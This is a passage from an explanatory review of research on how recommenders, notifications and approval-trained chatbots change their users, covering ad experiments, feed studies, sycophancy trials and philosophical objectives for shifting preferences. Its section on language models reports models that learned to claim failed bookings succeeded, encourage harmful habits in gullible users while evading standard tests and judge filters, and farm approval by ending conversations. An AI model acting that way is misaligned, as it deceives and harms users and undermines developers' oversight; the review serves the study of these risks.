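Consent doesn't necessarily protect participants, who may agree to receive prompts and share their data without being told that the algorithm could change how much they rely on it. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25. Few of the studies discussed ethics in detail, and none described a way for participants to consent separately to how particular kinds of data would influence the algorithm's decisions.

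Most of those interventions used fixed rules, such as offering help when stress passes a certain level, so the problem isn't limited to algorithms that learn. Some researchers may have had safeguards they didn't report, but readers of those studies can't tell what participants knew about the system designed to change their behavior.

Guan and colleagues suggest dynamic consent, in which people can see how an app uses their data and change their permissions over time. Five young people they consulted also wanted more control over notifications and data. A trial of a learning algorithm could use dynamic consent to tell participants when the algorithm's policy had changed substantially and ask whether they wanted to continue. Participants could then decide whether to accept a policy that didn't exist when they enrolled, but this would work only if someone had noticed what the new policy was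 doing.

The finished Oralytics trial provides little evidence about lasting change, because it had no comparison group. It does provide evidence that the algorithm learned something about when prompts help. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no benefit in a particular situation, and compared what the algorithm learned in the simulations with what it had learned in the real trial. They concluded that it had correctly learned to favor prompts in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts were ineffective in the morning for people who were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

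Trella and colleagues planned to begin a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, in spring 2025. Even with a comparison group, they would have to keep measuring after the prompts stopped to find out whether participants had formed a habit or become dependent on prompts.

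## Have deployed recommenders and notifications changed their users?

Deployed systems have measurably changed what their users click on, whom they follow and sometimes what they think about politics. But no public study appears to show that a deployed recommender learned to change its users because the change raised its score.

### What people learn from ads

Some of the best evidence of lasting change comes from the ads on Google's search page. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. Google's researchers call these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the researchers measured them.

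An ordinary A/B test, which shows two random groups different versions of a page, can't isolate lasting changes in users. If version B has more ads, its users' clicks depend both on the current page and on how months of seeing such pages have changed them. The page's immediate effect also varies with the season and other software updates, which can hide the lasting change.

The researchers solved this by showing both groups the same page again after the treatment, which usually lasted about three months. Suppose version A has two ads and version B has four, and afterwards everyone sees two. If the former A group then clicks on 5% of ads and the former B group on 4.5%, the months of extra ads must have made the B group about a tenth less likely to click, because both groups are now seeing the same page.

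This method gives no results until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a comparison that runs during it. Each day they drew a new random group from a large pool of users who normally saw A, and showed them B for one day. The long-term B group saw the same page that day, so any difference came from what the two groups had seen before. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' readiness to click changed gradually and then levelled off.

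The experiments tracked browser cookies, not people, so someone who deleted their cookies looked like a new user. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the quality of the ads reliably predicted the change. They measured a habit of attention, averaged over many users, and didn't ask anyone what they thought of ads.

Google then used the results to change its ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same research, fewer ads can be neutral or even positive for business in the long run.

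So Google had a financial reason to change its users, which in this case was a reason to show fewer and better ads. But engineers measured the effect and wrote it into the ad system's objective, rather than the system discovering it by trial and error.

### Political feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. The experiment lasted seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

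The table shows the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Conservative accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |
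| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The four increases from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

Some of the change outlasted the algorithm's direct influence. On the chronological feed, people who had switched to the algorithm saw, or would have seen, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed off it, because they had followed more of those accounts. This comparison relies on the few hundred people who installed a browser extension.

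A list of followed accounts can keep shaping a feed even if the person's opinions haven't changed. The researchers measured opinions while participants were still using their assigned feeds, so we don't know whether the new opinions would have lasted without the algorithm. The experiment also doesn't show that changing people's opinions made them use X more. The algorithm promoted entertainment as well as conservative posts, and people may simply have liked what they saw.

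Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner Meta during the 2020 US election, changed what people saw, for example by replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that the experiments affected what people saw more clearly than what they believed.

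Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that Meta's participants had already been using the algorithm, and people may keep following the accounts it introduced them to after it is switched off. If so, the Meta results show that switching an algorithm off does little, but they don't show that it never had an effect. The explanation is uncertain because most people on X who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

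Researchers have also tested feeds designed to reduce hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. One of their five algorithms promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from credible sources.

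Taken together, the five algorithms narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found an effect of about two points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes might have a larger effect if they also reached phones.

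These results show that ranking can shift feelings about political opponents, at least while the ranking is in place. They compare the new algorithms with the platforms' usual ones, so they don't show whether the usual ones had made people more hostile than they would have been without an algorithm.

### Video and notifications

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a Chinese short-video app. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for one week in 2022, the app promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. It promoted them to a random tenth of its users and stopped for each person once a clip had appeared in their feed.

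The researchers followed 200,000 users through that week and the eight weeks after it. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became undetectable.

Only 18% of the treatment group saw a clip, so the results imply that the campaign nearly doubled late-night use among those who did. That is hard to believe as the direct effect of a single video about going to sleep. The researchers argue that people's reactions revealed an interest in celebrities and related entertainment that the recommender had been neglecting, and that it then showed them more of this content.

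People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories rather than a stronger attachment to the app. Part of their evidence is that people didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

Google's method of giving both groups the same treatment afterwards wouldn't show whether the users themselves had changed. After the campaign, the same ranking rule applied to everyone, but the recommender had learned different things about the two groups and kept showing them different videos. The lasting difference in behavior could come from changes in the people or from the recommender's records about them. The experiment measured only behavior, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

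The sleep reminders appeared inside the app, so they also provide little evidence about notifications that prompt people to return to it. The Drink Less trial provides clearer evidence about those, but only of a short-term effect. Public research has not established whether commercial notifications create a lasting habit of checking an app.

### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Some engineers have wanted recommenders to change their users. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) says that the main promise of reinforcement learning for recommenders is to identify users' hidden state and influence it, for example by creating new interests or improving satisfaction. It says this is hard because a policy's effects may build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and the methods available at the time had very short horizons.

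In one model, a recommender can offer "chocolate", which is immediately appealing but makes people less satisfied with the service over time, or "kale", which is less appealing but makes them more satisfied. A person's engagement with an item is the item's appeal multiplied by the person's satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose satisfaction is 0.5, and the appeal is 10 minutes for chocolate and 6 for kale. Offering kale instead of chocolate loses 2 minutes of viewing immediately. If kale leaves satisfaction 0.01 higher than chocolate would have, and later items are an even mix of the two, the gain on the next item is about 0.08 minutes. If that gain shrinks by 1% with each further item, the total is about 8 minutes. Kale is the better choice, but its benefit is spread over hundreds of items and is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in people's viewing.

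Mladenov and colleagues' remedy is to make the policy repeat each choice several times, so small effects add up and become easier to detect. They tested this in simulations of user satisfaction. The same technique could help an algorithm discover a slow change that benefits only the company, such as the one produced by three nudges in a row. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that the problem of long horizons seems solvable, though such approaches still need real-world study.

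YouTube has described a deployed system in some detail. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, explain how it ranks videos to maximize long-term satisfaction. For each video, the system estimates the chance that the viewer clicks on it and the chance that they leave the page instead. It also estimates the "lift", which is how much more future reward follows a click than follows leaving. The video's score is

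click chance ÷ (click chance + leaving chance) × lift.

Suppose one video has a 30% chance of a click, a 10% chance of the viewer leaving and a lift of 3, so it scores 2.25. Another has a 20% chance of a click, a 20% chance of the viewer leaving and a lift of 6, so it scores 3. The second video ranks higher, even though people are less likely to click on it, because of what they are expected to do afterwards.

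The reward measures people's satisfaction with the videos they watch. Wu and colleagues don't give the discount factor. The system learns from the past few days of users' activity by adding up the rewards that followed each choice. A change in users that takes months to increase the reward wouldn't show up in those totals.

The system also assumes that future rewards depend only on which video a person clicks, so it can't account for the effects of videos that people see but don't click. That would make it hard for this system to learn the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where the recommender polarized partisans by showing them articles from the opposing side that they rarely clicked.

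In live experiments lasting about a week, the first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and an improved model of clicking added 0.66%. Wu and colleagues don't report any test of whether viewers' tastes or habits changed. Engineers also used live experiments to adjust the reward and decide which versions to launch. This resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, which could reward influence even when the inner algorithm was short-sighted.

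According to Wu and colleagues, the rankers at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, use a formula to combine predictions of users' behavior. The companies then search for the best settings for that formula, in some cases with reinforcement learning. One of the Kuaishou papers that Wu and colleagues cite is about increasing user retention, or getting people to come back. A search for settings that increase retention can optimize for behavior further in the future than the predictions in the formula cover.

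Even a bandit can have a long horizon if its reward covers a long period. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a bandit developed at Spotify to find content that brings long-term satisfaction. The full reward takes several weeks to observe, so the algorithm predicts it from early signals. It can favor content for its effects weeks later, even though it doesn't plan a sequence of actions.

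Research on long-term recommendation often doesn't check whether users have changed. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) evaluates its method on two datasets by how long interactions last and how much reward they bring. Both measures could be high whether users find the service useful or use it out of habit.

*CALMRec* (2026) proposes separately estimating what a person wants at the moment, their lasting preferences, and how much the recommender has already exposed them to something. This is meant to keep the system from treating heavy exposure as a preference.

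None of this work shows a deployed policy benefiting from changes it had made to its users. The published evaluations didn't test for exploitation in Kasirzadeh and Evans' sense, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### How much could these studies have missed?

Sceptics can argue that recommenders mostly detect what people already like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of two million Netflix users. It compares how likely people are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation.

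Netflix users who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than users who aren't. One study attributes 51.3% of this difference to selection, since the people who get the recommendation were already more likely to watch the title. Another 41.9% comes from targeting people on whom the recommendation has a larger effect. The remaining 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have regardless of who received it. The study also estimates that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16%.

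This is good evidence that matching matters, but it doesn't show that tastes are stable. The model lets preferences change with a person's viewing history, and the researchers didn't try to separate the effects of past viewing from pre-existing differences between people. If last year's recommendations had given someone a taste for crime dramas, this year's model could count that taste as selection.

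The field experiments also support the sceptics. The effects on attitudes were small, and seven weeks of X's algorithm didn't detectably change users' partisanship. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's feeds depend largely on the accounts they follow, even when an algorithm ranks the posts. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that most people rarely see misleading or untrustworthy content on these platforms.

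But if only a few people see such content, an average could hide a large effect on them. An average shift of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.03, or that 3% of people moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably how the effects differed between groups.

Some changes may also take longer than the experiments lasted. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

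Short experiments can show an effect in the wrong direction. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more at first because they can't find what they want, but more of them eventually leave. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of months, so a short study's result could depend on when it took place.

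Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Novelty and Primacy* that the effects of a new feature can shrink or grow as people get used to it. A small effect after seven weeks therefore may not keep growing at the same rate for years. In Google's ad experiments, people changed for a while and then settled at a new level.

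## What happens when language models are trained on their users' approval?

Language models trained on their users' approval can learn to flatter people and hide failures from them. Most of these tactics win approval without changing anyone, but in one simulated setting a model got better ratings by influencing what people did next.

The most detailed evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

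1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the model more likely to reply as it did in the thumbs-up conversations, and less likely to reply as it did in the thumbs-down ones.

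The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel room, restaurant table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
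| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so more users go ahead |
| Politics | A view on a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although it went against the model's safety training. In one therapy conversation, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medicine from work was a clever plan, and advised her how to avoid getting caught. Problematic behavior also increased in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

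### Singling out the users who reward it

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran versions of therapy talk in which only some users were "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them this encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

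Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the gameable users raises it by 0.06. Training for higher ratings therefore favors a model that can tell the two groups apart.

In the main experiment, the model could target gameable users from a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When the profiles instead differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red. In a third version, nothing distinguished the two groups until the conversation began, yet the model still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

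These extra versions don't show that a model could find a 2% minority without a revealing profile, because half of their users were gameable.

### What the tests and filters missed

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful models. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one of toxicity, none of which involves a gullible user asking for permission to gamble. The sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences.

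Scores often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. A test on randomly chosen users would also include few of the people the model targets.

The researchers added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, the model still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations. But the model did better on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the safety training had worked.

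The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge often failed to flag this, even though its instructions explicitly described hiding errors as deception.

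The judge filtered out most of the clearly harmful therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering removed some ways of earning approval but did not change what users approved of.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to write down its reasons before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it wrote that validating a methamphetamine user's beliefs would keep him coming back, even though training had never rewarded return visits. The reasons a model gives may therefore not match what its training rewarded.

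### Which of these behaviors change the user?

In the therapy-talk and politics settings, the conversation ends after one reply, and the rating depends on how well that reply suits what the user already wants. So the model could earn the same approval without changing the user's preferences. In the booking setting, it earns approval by giving the user a false belief about what it has done.

In the advice setting, by contrast, the model's ratings improve if the user goes ahead with the harmful choice. Leaving out the drawbacks would not bring this extra reward if the reply couldn't affect that choice. This setting comes closest to exploited tampering, in which a policy takes advantage of its effects on the user.

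But the simulation covers a single short conversation and doesn't show a lasting change in taste. Williams and colleagues call all four results "feedback gaming" because they think "tampering" better describes deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values.

The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that a model might learn to encourage only the users who would, at least initially, enjoy the harmful choice. This is plausible, but their experiment with a 2% minority used the therapy-talk setting, not the advice setting.

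### Do real users reward the same behavior?

The main objection to these experiments is that language models supplied all the feedback, following instructions that led them to reward harmful replies. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

Meta has tried training on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a model to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

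Researchers tested two versions of a language model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained with a small weight on users' heart reactions got 9.7% more hearts than a baseline model, and the version trained with a larger weight got 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

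The version with the larger weight also started saying goodbye too often, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the model sometimes ended conversations needlessly. This is feedback gaming with real users, but it is much less harmful than the behavior in the simulations. Han and colleagues measured reactions to messages, so their test can't show whether the users changed.

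Evidence also suggests that real users approve of some potentially harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

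In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users later regretted following Claude's advice. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many then said the words didn't feel like their own.

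People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and most of the study measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Still, the study makes the simulated feedback seem more plausible. Training on these ratings could reward some of the same behavior, though Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether it had done so in Claude.

### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows that a company's checks can miss this kind of problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. According to the company, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

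OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The update added users' ratings to the reward signals and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

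Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update, even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. In a small trial, people seemed to like the new model, and the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Users already liked agreement, so training could reward it immediately. Nothing in this account suggests that the model had learned to change people so that they would give better ratings later. Flattery can still change people, even if training never rewarded the change.

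### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less agreeable one. After eight exchanges, on seven-point scales, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

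Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. A company training on those ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to make amends.

In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, but the alternative reply agreed with the people who had judged the user to be in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less certain rather than flattery making them more certain.

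*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot to separate these effects. The study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot became relatively more inclined to seek advice from it rather than from friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend detectably less time with other people, and they were no more certain of their views than the neutral group.

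In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that the choice of comparison matters, but it doesn't contradict the results on apologizing, which measured something else.

Evidence on how sycophantic models affect people's opinions is also mixed. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). But a model that flatters people can still give them information that changes their minds. In an experiment quoted by the website Human Progress, advice from a sycophantic model moved 1,500 people away from their initial leanings on average, across 30 kinds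 of decision.

### Weeks of company

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can become attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", for example by having it express emotions or show a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, and the participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

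At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But averaged over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. Afterwards, their interest in seeking AI companionship in future was almost 6 points higher, while their emotional and social health was no better.

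The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is an early sign of possible dependence, but it isn't enough to diagnose addiction.

A study of ChatGPT provides weaker evidence about dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after accounting for their starting scores. But people chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. The study also had no comparison group that didn't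 use a chatbot.

The researchers did randomly assign how the chatbot communicated. People given an expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. So a design choice can increase use, but the study doesn't show that this extra use made people lonelier.

### Feedback, memory and engagement

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a release over it even if users liked the model. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. Han and colleagues at Meta suggested going further and using retention, engagement and trust as future training signals. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, warn that training on short-term preferences may fail to protect users' long-term interests.

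OpenAI has also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly. Memory could help a model recognize who responds well to flattery, as the profiles did in the simulations. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had little effect on how much people liked it, although it made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend.

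OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't specify how to measure it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that ratings after a month would favor a relationship-seeking chatbot less than ratings on the first day. But if OpenAI measured satisfaction by whether people came back, users' growing attachment could raise the chatbot's score even as they enjoyed it less.

Training a model to pursue delayed rewards may be difficult. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model didn't become much more harmful than it did with one or two steps. They blame their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

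## Which changes in a person are legitimate?

Teachers, therapists and stop-smoking apps all try to change people, so a standard that forbade every change would rule them out too. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor hinder legitimate changes. A feed that kept a teenager's tastes fixed for ten years would hinder legitimate change, even if it served those tastes well.

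### Eight objectives and a would-be poet

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue for a person whose preferences change. They adapt one of their test cases from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he did, he would come to dislike a poet's life.

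Suppose Derek the dreamer values each day as a poet at 10, Derek the poet values it at −10, and both value any other day at 0. (The −10 is Carroll and colleagues' figure, and the others are illustrative.) If the assistant has him writing for 29 days, the month would be worth 290 to the dreamer and −290 to the poet who lives through it.

The table shows the best plan under each objective for Derek and for Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. When several plans tie, the table lists the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

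| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Derek | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | Influence him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Encourage him | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Encourage him | Leave him alone |
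| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the present step | Encourage him | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

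Carroll and colleagues think it is wrong to push Derek into poetry or Bob into conspiracy theories, though they accept that readers may disagree. Their judgment about Derek is easier to dispute, since a person can reasonably care more about writing poems than about being happy.

If both verdicts are right, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD get both cases right without a designer choosing which version of each man to trust, and they do so by having the system do nothing. A designer who picks a privileged version can also get both cases right, but only by picking the changed Derek and the unchanged Bob. Always trusting the earlier self gets Derek's case wrong, and always trusting the later self gets Bob's wrong.

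### Judging by the person's first preferences

The argument for using initial preferences is that a system gains nothing by changing someone if the changed person's opinion never counts. But Derek initially wants to become a poet, and becoming one changes him, so the system can satisfy his initial preference only by changing him.

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also lead to lock-in, where the system keeps those preferences from developing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user named Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

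In another example, based on a cooking game, a robot helps a player who likes delivering finished soups. Doing any task makes the player enjoy it more. A robot that follows the player's first preferences has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would raise the score, because they might start to enjoy it. Asking a person about their preferences again from time to time may not help, because someone whose preferences the system has kept from changing can repeat the old answer.

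### Judging by how the person feels afterwards

People often understand a choice better once they have lived with it, which is the best argument for relying on their final judgement. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. A nudge passes if the people nudged would consider themselves better off afterwards, given time, full information and clear thinking.

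In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) describes someone who wants to remain child-free until a government nudge leads them to adopt. They bond with the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of whether the person later approves of it, but only because it changed the values they use to judge it. Pettigrew also discusses Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that one, but her later gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

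In Derek's case, final judgement produces an odd plan. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. Once he has gone back to only dreaming of poetry, he approves of all the days he disliked while he was writing.

Final judgement can also fail to favor one option over another. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) points out that after a life-changing experience, people might be happy with their choice whichever option they took. By the same reasoning, if a feed could make someone either a contented gardener or a contented political activist, that person would report satisfaction in a survey either way.

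An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after the change. In Pettigrew's version, people judge by a weighted average of what they value at different times. Suppose the future parent in the example now values a child-free life at 10 and parenthood at 6, and will later value them at 4 and 12. With equal weights, parenthood scores higher, by 9 to 7. If the later values get only a fifth of the weight, the child-free life scores higher, by 8.8 to 7.2. The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues see no settled way to set them.

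### Comparing with life without the system

People's preferences change even when no system interferes, so a designer could judge each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This standard allows for growing up, and it gives the system no credit for tastes it created.

But someone's natural path may be a bad one. A smoker whom nobody helps will often go on smoking. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that what would happen without intervention is a poor standard where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For an educational system, it suggests comparing the student's development with what it would have been under a human tutor. That seems sensible, but it means deciding what good teaching is before measuring any departure from it.

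The constrained objective is stricter because it forbids any departure from the natural path. A teacher who succeeded in changing what a pupil cared about would break this rule.

### Appealing to an ideal version of the person

The preferences given priority could be the person's own, minus their mistakes. One proposal is to ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This works best when a change comes from learning. For example, someone who stops wanting a medicine after reading about its side effects now has better-informed preferences.

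*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates such cases from genuine value change, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Someone who drifts from loving city life to loving the countryside may not have corrected any error. More information won't show which version of the person an assistant should serve, and a designer who picks one makes a value judgement on the person's behalf.

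Nobody can interview the ideal version either. Carroll and colleagues note that one philosophical account requires an ideal judge to be omniscient.

### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal starts from a property they call unambiguous desirability. A policy π has it if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every θ,

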